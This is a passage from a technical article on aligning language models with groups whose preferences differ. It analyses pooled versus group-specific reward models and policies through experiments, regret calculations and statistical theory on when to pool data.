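|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO models, groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
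| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One pooled DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The third option helped the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the results with known groups remained. The third personality did better with the pooled model. In a second test, each simulated annotator answered 32 opinion-survey questions as someone from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. Accuracy averaged over the four countries was 74.0% when the countries were known, 73.5% with EM-DPO and 73.0% with one pooled model, so clustering had little room to improve accuracy. After clustering, the method can also merge the policies into one by minimising the largest regret of any group.

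### Detecting disagreement without naming groups

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that works with anonymous comparisons. Distributional preference learning trains a reward model to output a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the model predicts that people prefer a to b with probability

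Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values. A response with a wide distribution has predicted win rates closer to 50% against all its alternatives, so training can learn the widths from the pattern of rates across many pairs. The measure r² is the share of the total variation in reward that comes from differences between the responses' means. A low value indicates that something missing from the model's input affects people's choices.

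On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together, although the model never saw which criterion an annotator had used. Using the widths of the reward distributions also made the model more cautious. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. In the version with fixed reward values, ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their distributions reduced this to 13.4%, while ranking by the mean raised it to 32.1%. Ranking by the bottom 1% also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%.

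These results don't contradict Proposition 5.2, because the method adds the assumption that a person's reward for one response is independent of their reward for the other. Groups violate this assumption, since the people who like long summaries are the ones who dislike short ones. In the summary example, all the pooled rates are within 0.4 percentage points of 50%, and the formula can reproduce them using reward distributions with nearly equal means and any widths. The r² would be close to zero, but the same would be true if everyone chose at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count inconsistent choices as a form of hidden context, and they leave open when the estimated distributions are accurate. A developer can use the method to find prompts that need richer labels, but not to identify the groups or what each of them wants.

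The costs in the following table are for collecting the labels, plus any extra models that the method has to train.

| Label design | What it identifies | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comparisons | The pooled choice rate for each pair, and so the Borda order; distributional preference learning can flag unexplained variation | One label per comparison |
| Comparisons with a "no preference" option | Also the share of people with no preference | One label per comparison, some of which favour neither response |
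| Two comparisons per person, linked | How much choice rates vary between people, and roughly how much rewards do | Twice the labels on a subset, and a record of which labels belong together |
| One choice among three responses per person | The distribution of rewards, if they are linear in known features | More reading per label, and a very large number of people |
| Many comparisons per person, with an identifier | Approximate groups and a policy for each, through EM-DPO | Enough labels per person to place them, K policies to train, and a guess at K |
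| A group label on every comparison | Each group's reward differences, and so the average-reward policy | Knowing the groups that matter, and K reward models |
| A label from every group on every pair | The average-reward policy without reward models | K labels per pair, most of them discarded if the groups disagree |

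## How to measure the drift on real preference data

The formulas for drift and regret use each group's rewards, which a developer with real data does not have. The developer can still estimate how much pooling hurts a group by training several models on different parts of the data and testing them on people outside the training set.

### Which models to train

First set aside some people from each group, with all of their comparisons, as that group's test set. The split should be by person, because a model tested on new comparisons from people in its training data can score well by learning their individual habits. Suppose that group u supplies n_u of the N comparisons that remain. Then train three models from the same starting point:

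- a pooled model on all N comparisons
- a model on group u's n_u comparisons alone
- a small pooled model on n_u comparisons drawn at random from everyone.

Without the small pooled model, the developer can't tell how much other people's preferences hurt a group and how much the extra data helps it. Suppose that the loss on group u's test set is 0.66 for the small pooled model, 0.62 for the group's own model and 0.61 for the full pooled model. At equal sample sizes, the other groups' preferences raise the loss by 0.04. The extra data then lowers it by 0.05, for a net improvement of 0.01. A developer who trained only the other two models would see just that small improvement and could easily conclude that the groups agree.

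The gap at equal sample sizes could also be luck. To check, reassign people to groups at random, keeping the group sizes and moving all of a person's comparisons together, then retrain and measure the gap again. If the real gap is larger than the gaps from 19 such shuffles, the probability of that happening with meaningless groups is one in 20. (Each shuffled group is a random sample of everyone, so these runs also serve as repeats of the small pooled model.)

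A final check is to retrain the full pooled model with group u making up, say, 50%, 25% and 10% of a dataset of fixed size. Drift should grow as the group's share falls. If the gap stays the same, it probably has another cause, such as harder prompts or less consistent annotators in that group.

| Comparison on group u's test set | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| Group's own model against small pooled model | Drift, at equal sample size |
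| Small pooled model against full pooled model | Sampling error that more data removes |
| Group's own model against full pooled model | Net effect of pooling on the group |
| Real groups against shuffled groups | How large a gap chance alone produces |
| Full pooled model at several group shares | Whether the gap behaves like drift |

The pooled models should train on individual labels, not on the majority votes or combined rankings that *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes as the usual practice. Otherwise the baseline includes the effect of aggregating the labels as well as the effect of pooling the groups.

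### What to measure on the test sets

Most studies report accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the person's chosen response higher. The summary example shows what accuracy can miss. The table assumes unlimited data and equal numbers of all three pairs, and counts a tie as half right.

| Group | Accuracy, own reward | Accuracy, pooled reward | Loss, own reward | Loss, pooled reward |
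|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 43% | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| B | 89% | 43% | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| C | 65% | 65% | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Pooling doesn't lower accuracy for group C, because the pooled reward also ranks medium first. But the pooled reward puts medium ahead by only 0.013, while C's own reward puts it ahead by 1, which raises C's loss. Accuracy also has a different ceiling for each group. Group C's members choose inconsistently, so no model can exceed 65% for them, though 65% would be a poor score for A. Repeated labels from the same people give an estimate of each group's ceiling.

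The developer can also measure drift in the trained policy's responses, which neither measure above covers, by estimating regret as β·KL(π‖π_u). To do this, the developer samples responses from the pooled policy, subtracts each response's log-probability under the group's own policy from its log-probability under the pooled policy, averages the differences and multiplies by β. The group's own policy contains sampling error too, so it helps to repeat the calculation for two policies trained on separate halves of the group's data. If the estimate for those two policies is just as large, the estimate for the pooled policy isn't evidence of drift.

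Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two models requires a large test set. If the models rank 20% of the test pairs differently, the standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point with 2,000 comparisons, and larger if those comparisons come from only a few people.

### When one group outnumbers the other

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different written preferences. They trained a single reward model on the pooled choices and varied each group's share of the data. The last column below, which is not from their paper, weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data.

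| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain average | Average weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

The minority lost 28 points of accuracy, and the final model ranked responses against the minority's preferences more than half the time. On a test set with the same mix of people as the training set, mean accuracy would have been almost the same in the first row and the last, so each group's accuracy matters as well as the mean.

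Drift changes gradually with a group's share, but most of the fall in accuracy happens between 1:1 and 2:1 because accuracy depends only on which response ranks higher. If two groups disagree equally strongly about a pair, the ranking flips as soon as one has more than half the data, and further increases in its share make little difference to accuracy.

The 1:1 row also suggests that the groups did not disagree on every pair. When two groups disagree about a pair, a single reward model can match only one of them. If both groups labelled the same test pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of those pairs for one model to reach accuracies of 0.668 and 0.704. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on the minority alone at each ratio, so it does not show how much of the missing accuracy was attainable.

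Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies on these and two similar datasets, and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers with those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B. When the groups were the same size, the second group's win rate was between 52% and 54% in the three datasets. When that group was outnumbered 10:1, its win rate was between 45% and 46%, so GPT-4 preferred the starting model's answers for that group. The majority's win rate stayed between 54% and 56%. A policy trained to maximise the reward of whichever group was worse off scored between 54% and 60% for both groups. The test used only 50 prompts, so the standard error of each win rate is about 7 points. No single drop is convincing, but the minority's win rate fell by 7 or 8 points in all three datasets.

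### Survey answers from real people

Shirali and colleagues looked for the effects of pooling in 19 Pew Research Center surveys, each of thousands of Americans. They grouped respondents by party leaning and took the logarithm of the share choosing each answer as the group's reward for that answer, up to a constant. They used these rewards to calculate how each group would choose between any two answers, and then used those choices to calculate the Borda count under any way of sampling the alternatives.

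In 306 of 1,519 questions (20%), changing how often each answer was sampled could alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 of those it could alter the top answer. For half of the 306, a shift of less than 0.23 in total variation from even sampling was enough to change the ranking. For the other 80%, the ranking stayed the same however often each answer was sampled, as long as every answer was sampled sometimes.

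Their main example uses a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The sample was 45% Republicans, 48% Democrats, and 7% people who named neither party or refused to say. With even sampling, the Borda count puts "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it second or third. The average reward is highest for "not at all likely", which Republicans ranked first and the group with no party ranked second. Changing the sampling by 0.2 in total variation was enough to change the Borda winner.

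Shirali and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and note that the Borda and average-reward rankings agreed on most of the questions they examined. They suggest that the parties' answers were often similar enough that a single reward function would have been adequate. Party is one of the sharper divisions in American opinion, so this is some evidence that pooling often does little harm to the ranking.

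The evidence is indirect, though, because the survey respondents didn't compare pairs of responses and nobody trained a model on the survey data. The calculation also assumes that everyone in a party has the same rewards, which hides any disagreement within the party. And people's answers about their next car may not resemble their preferences between two responses from an assistant.

### Training that uses the groups

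In the Llama-3-8B test described earlier, training on unanimous labels from simulated groups raised agreement with the average reward by about 4 points for both reward models and policies. Shirali and colleagues ran the test with five random seeds and saw an improvement each time, but the gain for policies ranged from 1.0 to 8.7 points. Agreement with the average reward does not measure any one group's loss.

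Wang and colleagues tested their method, P-GRPO, on real people's choices. They used film histories from about 6,000 users of the MovieLens website to train an eight-billion-parameter model to pick, from four candidates, the film a user watched next. They sorted users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, and compared each response's reward with past rewards in the user's cluster.

| Training method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
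|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| P-GRPO, one cluster | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| P-GRPO, ten random clusters | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
| P-GRPO, ten real clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

The random clusters are the shuffled control from the protocol, and they do useful work here. The method with random clusters was no better than standard GRPO, so nearly all of the 3.8-point gain depends on the clusters being real. With half of the cluster labels replaced at random, accuracy was 74.3%, so the method tolerates a fair amount of misclassification. (Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues give 63.8% and 65.8% for GRPO and P-GRPO with four candidates, a gain of only 2 points.)

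The drop in the gap between clusters from 12.5 to 11.3 points is harder to interpret. If ten groups each had 200 test cases and a true accuracy of 75%, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points between the best and the worst. This gap grows with the number of groups and shrinks with their size. When Wang and colleagues used 50 clusters, the gap reached 26.9 points, and they attribute the increase to clusters with too little data. A fair comparison would test every method on the same groups and report a standard error for each group.

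More importantly, this experiment doesn't measure drift in the sense used here, where different groups send the same prompt and the model has to compromise between them. Its prompts included the user's age, gender, occupation and viewing history, so the model could give each cluster its own answer. The gain therefore shows that GRPO had not made full use of that information.

The paper's tests on written text used other models as judges. Across two judges and three versions of the judging instructions, P-GRPO beat GRPO in 67% to 75% of comparisons on book reviews but only 50% to 56% on descriptions of music. The judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.46 for books and 0.52 for music. The judges gave the same overall ranking but often disagreed about individual texts.

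### Giving some people more accurate labels

A developer who can't afford labels from everyone may fill the gaps with a model's guesses, which are more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied which people's guessed labels to replace with true ones. They used collections of synthetic personas and measured how well predicted choice probabilities matched the personas' choices (one minus the average squared error). They reported this score separately for the average persona, the worst-served 10% and a designated target group of 10%, which is the kind of reporting the protocol calls for.

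Doubling the target group's priority directed more than a third of the true labels to it and made its training labels 9 to 10 points more accurate, while labels for the average persona and the worst-served personas became less accurate. But these differences in label quality had almost no effect on how well the final policy predicted a group's choices, perhaps because the training data included a description of each persona and the model could generalise from similar ones. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues trained policies under four priority settings, the setting changed each of the three scores by at most 0.13 points.

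The same caution about size applies to their main result. With true labels for 20% of comparisons, their method recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap between a policy trained only on guessed labels and one trained only on true labels. Another method recovered 50% to 59%, but the two methods' scores differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. The whole gap was therefore about 3 points at most, so the percentages can make minor differences look important.

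### How well simulated groups stand in for real ones

Most of the groups in these experiments are simulated, and simulation tends to exaggerate how sharply people divide. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a clustering algorithm sorted every simulated user into the correct group after four rounds. Real people are probably harder to sort, because they differ in many ways at once and do not follow a written rule.

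A paper may use a real dataset without using labels from real people. PRISM is a public collection of conversations in which about 1,500 people from many countries judged the answers of language models. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the participants' profiles, but GPT-4o played the participants and produced all of the roughly 110,000 preferences. The study also kept only controversial prompts and had another model rewrite responses to suit a particular user. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method can tell people apart, but it can't show how often they disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the material to make them disagree.

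*PEBS* (2026) uses the choices made by PRISM's participants. A pooled reward model with seven billion parameters, trained on 21,474 pairs from 1,113 people, predicted 64% of the choices of 278 other people. Disagreement between people could explain some of the remaining 36%, but so could inconsistent choices and the limits of the model. The model's limits explain at least part of it, since a model with half a billion parameters scored about 3 points lower. Separating the three causes would require the group-specific models and repeated labels described above.

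Measuring finer groups would also take more people. The test set has 5,402 pairs, and if the developer divided it into ten equal groups, the standard error of each group's accuracy would be about 2 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani note that finer groups describe people more precisely but leave fewer respondents for each estimate. Of the 70 works in their survey, only 29 state both what the model should do about disagreement and which real population its behaviour should match.

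Splitting the data by group has gained little in tests on real survey answers. In the four-country test by Chidambaram and colleagues, knowing each simulated annotator's country raised accuracy by only 1 point over a pooled model, and the parties in the Pew data often gave similar answers. But a small gap between split and pooled models is evidence only about the groups the developer chose to test, and people with opposite preferences can live in the same country. If groups A, B and C from the summary example were equally common in every country, a model trained for each country would be identical to the pooled one. The measured gap would be zero, even though two thirds of the people in every country had a regret of 1.30.

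Clustering people by their own choices is a better way to look for groups that matter, as long as the developer forms the clusters from one set of comparisons and measures the gap on another. Otherwise, the clusters will seem to disagree even if everyone chooses at random, because the algorithm groups people whose random choices happened to match.

Even a well-measured gap in how well models predict choices doesn't measure the gap in satisfaction, because the pairs in a test set are fixed and the trained policy may write responses unlike any of them. Ding and colleagues asked 13 people to rank responses from four policies on 96 combinations of persona and prompt. The policies trained with 20% and 100% true labels had almost the same average rank (2.30 and 2.31), but the one trained with 100% was ranked first more often (38% of the time against 27%). The raters were judging on behalf of the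 personas, not themselves. A direct test would be to have members of each real group compare the pooled model's answers with those of their own group's model, without telling them which is which.

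## When to pool, when to share part of the model and when to train separately

Even when groups disagree, a pooled model can serve a group better than a model trained only on that group's labels, because the group may have too few labels to train a good one. Pooling reduces random error by training on a larger sample, but it introduces drift, which more data cannot remove. Whether to pool therefore depends on how much data the developer has and how much the groups differ.

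### The break-even distance for two groups

We can calculate this trade-off exactly when training amounts to averaging noisy measurements. Suppose two groups, A and B (not the groups from the summary example), each have a target of d numbers, such as the weights they put on d features of a response. Each label is a measurement of its group's target, with independent noise of variance σ² in every coordinate. The groups supply n_A and n_B labels, N in total, and their targets are a distance δ apart.

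A model trained for A alone averages A's labels, and its expected squared distance from A's target is dσ²/n_A. A pooled model averages all N labels. Its random error is only dσ²/N, but it converges to a point that lies a fraction n_B/N of the way from A's target to B's. Its expected squared error for A is therefore

dσ²/N + (n_B/N)²·δ².

Pooling helps A when this is less than dσ²/n_A. Subtracting dσ²/N from both sides leaves dσ²·n_B/(n_A·N) on the right, and dividing by (n_B/N)² gives

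δ² < dσ²·(1/n_A + 1/n_B).

Swapping A and B leaves the condition unchanged, so pooling helps both groups or neither. The pooled model drifts further from the smaller group's optimum, but that group also gains more from the extra data. With d = 10, σ² = 1, n_A = 100 and n_B = 900, both groups break even when their optima are 0.33 apart.

| True distance δ | Error for A, separate | Error for A, pooled | Error for B, separate | Error for B, pooled |
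|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.0111 | 0.0100 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.0111 | 0.0104 |
| 0.33 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.213 | 0.0111 | 0.0125 |

At a distance of 0.5, pooling more than doubles group A's error but raises group B's by only an eighth.

With ten times as many labels from each group, the break-even distance falls to 0.105, so a developer who was right to pool two groups in a pilot study may need to train separate models on the full dataset.

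The developer doesn't know δ but can estimate it. The expected squared distance between the two groups' sample averages is δ² + dσ²(1/n_A + 1/n_B), where the second term is due to noise. So a reasonable rule is to pool if the observed squared distance is less than twice the noise term. In the example, this means pooling if the sample averages are less than 0.47 apart. If the noise is normal, the rule pools two identical groups 97% of the time and wrongly pools groups that are truly 0.5 apart about 10% of the time.

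A blend of the two averages can have a lower error than either pooling or separate training. If V_A and V_B are the errors of the separate models, and group A's estimate puts weight a on B's average and 1 − a on A's, the best weight is a = V_A/(V_A + V_B + δ²), which gives A an error of V_A·(V_B + δ²)/(V_A + V_B + δ²). At the break-even distance, where pooling and separate training both have an error of 0.100, blending reduces it to 0.055. The developer still has to maintain a separate model for each group, but each model also uses the other group's data.

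### More data from one group moves the target

If δ is 0.4 and group A has 100 labels, pooling them with 100 labels from B lowers A's error from 0.100 to 0.090. With 900 labels from B instead, A's error rises to 0.140. The extra labels cut the random error from 0.05 to 0.01, but they also move the pooled target from halfway between the groups to nine tenths of the way from A to B.

A developer who knows which group each label came from can avoid this by weighting the labels. If group u supplies a share p_u of the labels and should have a share q_u, each of its labels gets a weight of q_u/p_u. This increases the random error. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) measures the increase with an effective sample size, the number of labels divided by Σ_u q_u²/p_u. If a minority supplies 10% of 1,000 labels and the developer wants both groups to count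 equally, the effective sample size is 360.

Unrepresentative data can still be worth buying if it is cheap. In Harding and colleagues' example, researchers want the average body mass index of a state in which 25% of adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 per measurement, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic, whose patients match the state, charges $2. With $1,000, the best plan is to take 152 measurements at the urban clinic and 424 at the rural one, average the active and inactive people separately, and combine the two averages using the state's proportions. By the formula above, this plan is worth 529 representative measurements, compared with 500 from spending everything at the rural clinic and 346 from spending everything at the urban one. The mixed plan gains only 6% over the rural clinic alone, and without the reweighting it would do worse, because about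 40% of its measurements come from active people, compared with 25% of the state.

Reweighting lets the developer choose which compromise a single model converges to, but each group's drift from that compromise remains.

### Results for many groups

The two-group calculation extends to m groups. Let R² be the average squared distance from the groups' targets to their overall mean, weighting each group by its share of the data. Averaged the same way, the error is R² + dσ²/N with pooling and m·dσ²/N with separate training. Pooling therefore has the lower average error when

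R² < (m − 1)·dσ²/N.

*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a much wider class of problems. Federated learning trains a model on data that stay on users' devices. Its standard algorithm repeatedly averages the updates from all devices into one shared model, which amounts to pooling. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex and that the groups have similar amounts of data. If R² is below a threshold of order m/N, pooling is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a worst-case error smaller by more than a constant factor. Above the threshold, training each group separately is minimax optimal. Since N/m is the average number of labels per group, the threshold falls when each group provides more labels but doesn't change when more groups of the same size are added.

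The constant factor can matter in practice. At the break-even distance in the two-group example, pooling and separate training are equally good under the theorem, although blending has little more than half the error of either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated methods could do better. They also point out that a developer doesn't need to know R² and can instead train both ways, compare the errors on test data and deploy the better one. The developer should make that comparison separately for each group, because a guarantee about the average error is weaker for a single group by a factor of N/n_u, which is 100 for a group with 1% of the data.

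The blend described earlier needs an estimate of how far apart the groups are. Duan and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, propose a method that adapts to that distance without needing an estimate of it. The method fits an estimate of each group's target together with a common centre, and adds a penalty of λ times the distance between each group's estimate and the centre. When each target is a single number, a group whose own average lies within λ of the centre gets the centre as its estimate, as if the developer had pooled it, and a group further away gets its own average moved towards the centre by λ. With λ = 0.2, a group whose average is 0.15 from the centre ends up at the centre, and one whose average is 0.5 away ends up 0.3 away.

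Duan and Wang prove that, up to constants and logarithms, their method's average error matches that of pooling or separate training, whichever is lower. A small fraction of groups can have targets unlike any other group's without adding much error, because each has limited influence on the centre. But the λ in their theorem is very large. For ten groups with 100 labels each and σ² = 1, it is at least 1.76, while the standard error of each group's own average is 0.1. A group could be 17 standard errors from the centre and the method would still pool it. In practice, the developer would have to tune λ on held-out data. Duan and Wang make this easier by reducing the choice to one constant for all groups.

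Their guarantee is useful when most groups are close to a common value. Without some assumption like this, it may be impossible to find the right datasets to combine. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) studies yes-or-no classification from many datasets of equal size. The same classifier is best for all of them, but some datasets are much more informative than others about the target population. Someone who knew which ones to use could keep improving as the number of datasets grew. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that no method can guarantee this improvement from the data alone, except when the labels have little noise, in which case pooling everything is nearly optimal. With a ranking of the datasets by how close they are to the target population, a simple procedure can combine them almost as well as possible.

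Their proof covers only very small datasets. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) shows that more data per group doesn't solve the problem, but its construction needs an enormous number of datasets. Halfway along the noise scale both papers use, the earlier proof allows at most two labels per dataset, while the new one allows any number n but requires at least nⁿ datasets. With ten labels each, that is at least ten billion datasets, of which only about one in 2,000 is informative. A developer with a handful of groups has far fewer datasets than this result requires.

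Hanneke and Xu also describe a case where pooling fails badly. One dataset is informative and the labels in all the others are coin flips, so in the pooled data the random labels obscure the useful ones. Their better method lists, for each dataset, every classifier that fits it about as well as the best one, then returns a classifier that appears on every list. The coin-flip datasets rule out almost nothing, so the choice depends mostly on the informative dataset. This relies on one classifier being right for every group. If the groups had different preferences, there might be no classifier on every list.

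The data requirements change again if one policy has to perform acceptably in every group. *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) considers a treatment policy learned from several hospitals' records and optimised for the worst case across them. The bound on the policy's shortfall is proportional to 1/√(size of the smallest source), so adding records from the largest hospital does not improve the bound.

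Merging similar hospitals into clusters makes the bound depend on the size of the smallest cluster instead of the smallest hospital, but adds a term for the differences within clusters. If the smallest hospital has 100 patient histories and joins one with 900, the original term shrinks by a factor of about 3. Merging improves the guarantee only if this reduction is larger than the added term. The result assumes that rewards and patients' progress depend linearly on known features, that the records cover the treatments the best policy would choose, and that someone has picked the clusters in advance.

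### What carries over to language models

None of these proofs covers ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, whose loss is not convex. The right value of d is also unclear, because describing how two groups' preferences differ may not take a billion numbers, even if the model has a billion parameters.

If one group chooses the first of two responses 55% of the time and another group chooses it 45% of the time, each label has a variance of about 0.25. By the break-even formula with d = 1, separate estimates are then better once each group has supplied about 50 labels for that pair. If the rates were 51% and 49%, it would take about 1,250. Groups A and B of the summary example differ so much about long and short summaries that one label from each is enough to make separate estimates better. Groups A and C choose medium over short equally often, so the developer should always pool their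 labels for that pair, even if the groups disagree about long summaries.

If the model has to learn each pair separately, the number of labels needed to break even grows in proportion to the number of pairs. For 1,000 unrelated pairs with a ten-point difference on each, separate training would need about 50,000 labels per group to break even. But if all 1,000 differences came from one preference, such as a liking for long answers, a model that could already recognise length would need to estimate only one number per group.

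A developer can follow Chen and colleagues' advice to train both ways and compare the results even when the training problem isn't convex, using the group-specific test sets described in the previous section. The break-even point moves as the dataset grows, so the comparison needs repeating. The theorems apply more directly if the developer freezes the network and trains only a final linear layer. With a small penalty on large weights, fitting that layer to preference comparisons is a smooth, strongly convex problem.

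### Sharing features and fitting a few weights per person

If people care about the same qualities but to different degrees, they can share most of a reward model. The shared part turns a response into k features, collected in a vector ψ(y), and person i has a vector of weights θ_i:

r_i(y) = ⟨ψ(y), θ_i⟩.

Two features are enough for the summary example. The first is length, with values −1, 0 and 1 for short, medium and long. The second is 1 for medium and 0 otherwise. Group A's weights are (2, −1), group B's are (−2, −1) and group C's are (0, 1). For group A this gives rewards of −2, −1 and 2, which are the original 0, 1 and 4 with 2 subtracted from each.

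Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, work out how much less data such a model needs. Suppose a pretrained network describes each response with d = 1,000 numbers, k = 10 combinations of them matter to people, and there are 500 raters. Fitting a separate linear reward for each rater means estimating 500,000 numbers. Learning ten shared features and each rater's weights on them means estimating 15,000, with 10,000 for the features and 5,000 for the weights.

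For M raters with n comparisons each, their upper bound on the squared shortfall in a person's reward is proportional to k²(1 + d/M)/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. When M is much larger than d, the d/M term, which comes from learning the features, becomes negligible, and the number of comparisons needed from each person depends on k but not on d. Their lower bound is proportional to k/n, so the number of comparisons actually needed may be up to k times smaller. For a person who wasn't in the training data, the model can reuse the features and fit only k weights.

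The formula shows how the number of labels required grows, but it can't be used to calculate that number. With the constants as Park and colleagues define them, reward differences of up to 4 multiply part of the bound by about ten million. The analysis also assumes that the raters are diverse enough to reveal every feature. If they all belonged to group A, the model could learn only one direction, A's reward. No multiple of that reward ranks medium first, so the model couldn't represent group C.

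Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on a language model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Training learns the features and the raters' weights together. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights by ordinary logistic regression, which works with few examples. They note that two other groups proposed this architecture at about the same time, one of them in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, which the previous section mentioned for its simulated PRISM participants.

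They trained a two-billion-parameter model on about 61,000 comparisons labelled by synthetic raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. They tested it on 500 synthetic users who weren't among the raters. After ten comparisons from each user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices, and it adapted well with 30.

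Refitting the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each user did not improve its performance. The model apparently lacked the features needed to tell people apart, so a developer who discards rater identifiers may be unable to personalise the model later. Barreto and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT‑4o the same ten comparisons in a prompt, and both predicted choices about as well as chance. Those models are several generations old, and current ones may do better.

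The synthetic users always chose consistently, and their tastes were exact sums of simple properties, the structure the method assumes. In a more realistic test, public reward models stood in for users, and personalising from 50 comparisons matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. But Barreto and colleagues kept only comparisons on which at least three of these stand-in users disagreed with the majority, so the results overstate how much personalisation would help on ordinary data.

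A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide whether to recruit more raters or collect more labels from each. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a model's training loss and its true loss across the population. For m raters with n labels each, the main term is proportional to

√((V_within/n + V_between)/m),

where V_within is the variance of the loss among one rater's labels and V_between is the variance of the average loss across raters. More labels per rater reduce only the first part. Suppose that V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and the budget is 10,000 labels.

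| Raters | Labels from each | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0102 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0037 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0022 |

The formula gives the best result with one label per rater, but a single binary choice provides almost no information about a person's weights, which the model is meant to fit. Collecting ten labels from each of 1,000 raters gives about four fifths of the improvement and provides some data for fitting the weights.

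### How many policies to train

If a developer can train more than one policy but not one for every group, the best plan is to divide the groups into clusters and give each cluster its own average-reward policy. In the summary example at β = 1, the average regret falls as follows:

| Policies | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.20 | 0.895 |
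| A with B, C alone | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.803 |
| A alone, B with C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.267 |
| One for each group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a second policy removes 70% of the cost if the developer clusters the groups well, by pairing C with either A or B, and 10% otherwise. Pairing C with B still leaves C worse off than when all the groups shared one policy, because the policy B and C share returns a short summary 67% of the time.

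The usual way to find clusters is to alternate between assigning each group to the policy that gives it the lowest regret and recomputing each policy for the groups assigned to it. Neither step can raise the average regret, but the procedure can stop before it reaches the best clustering. If A and B start in the same cluster, A's regret is 1.20 under their shared policy and would be 1.67 under C's, so A stays. B stays too, and the procedure stops at an average regret three times the lowest possible. Starting from several different clusterings reduces this risk.

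Developers should also recompute the default policy when they add a specialised one. If the developer gave group A its own policy but kept the old compromise for B and C, the average regret would be 0.48. Recomputing the default for B and C alone would lower the average regret to 0.267.

Each additional policy also adds random error, because the same data must support more estimates. Under standard large-sample theory, this error adds roughly K·d/(2N) to the average regret at β = 1, where K is the number of policies, d is the number of parameters in each, and N is the total number of demonstrations. Moving from two policies to three reduces the average regret from pooling by 0.267 but adds about d/(2N) from random error, so it lowers the total once N exceeds about 1.9·d. With 1,000 parameters per policy, that is about 1,900 demonstrations.

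Park and colleagues prove a bound with the same trade-off for reward models that each serve a cluster of people. As the number of clusters grows, the term for differences within clusters falls and the term for random error rises. Because the bound involves a fourth root, halving the random error could take 16 times as many labels from each person. That estimate is probably pessimistic, because the bound barely accounts for how much people in a cluster benefit from each other's labels.

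Competition between providers could also give people a choice of policies, but providers that compete for the most users won't necessarily specialise. Suppose the three groups are equally large and everyone picks the provider whose policy gives them the lower regret. One provider offers the average-reward policy. A rival returns short, medium and long summaries with probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, which lowers B's regret from 1.24 to 0.90 and C's from 0.20 to 0.18. The rival wins B and C, two thirds of the users, with a policy that differs only slightly from the average-reward policy. A stays with the first provider and still has a regret of 1.24.

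The first provider can then win back a majority, and the contest never settles. A policy that can't be improved for both A and B at once must be a weighted geometric mean of their two optima. The same holds for the other two pairs, and no policy in this example meets all three conditions. So for any policy, there is another that two of the three groups prefer.

### When the user's group is unknown

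Training several policies helps only if the developer can match users to them. When a new user arrives, the developer may know only the probabilities q_u that the user belongs to each group. The policy with the lowest expected regret is then the average-reward policy computed with q_u in place of the data shares. If rewards are linear in shared features, the developer can find this policy by treating the user's expected weights as the true ones.

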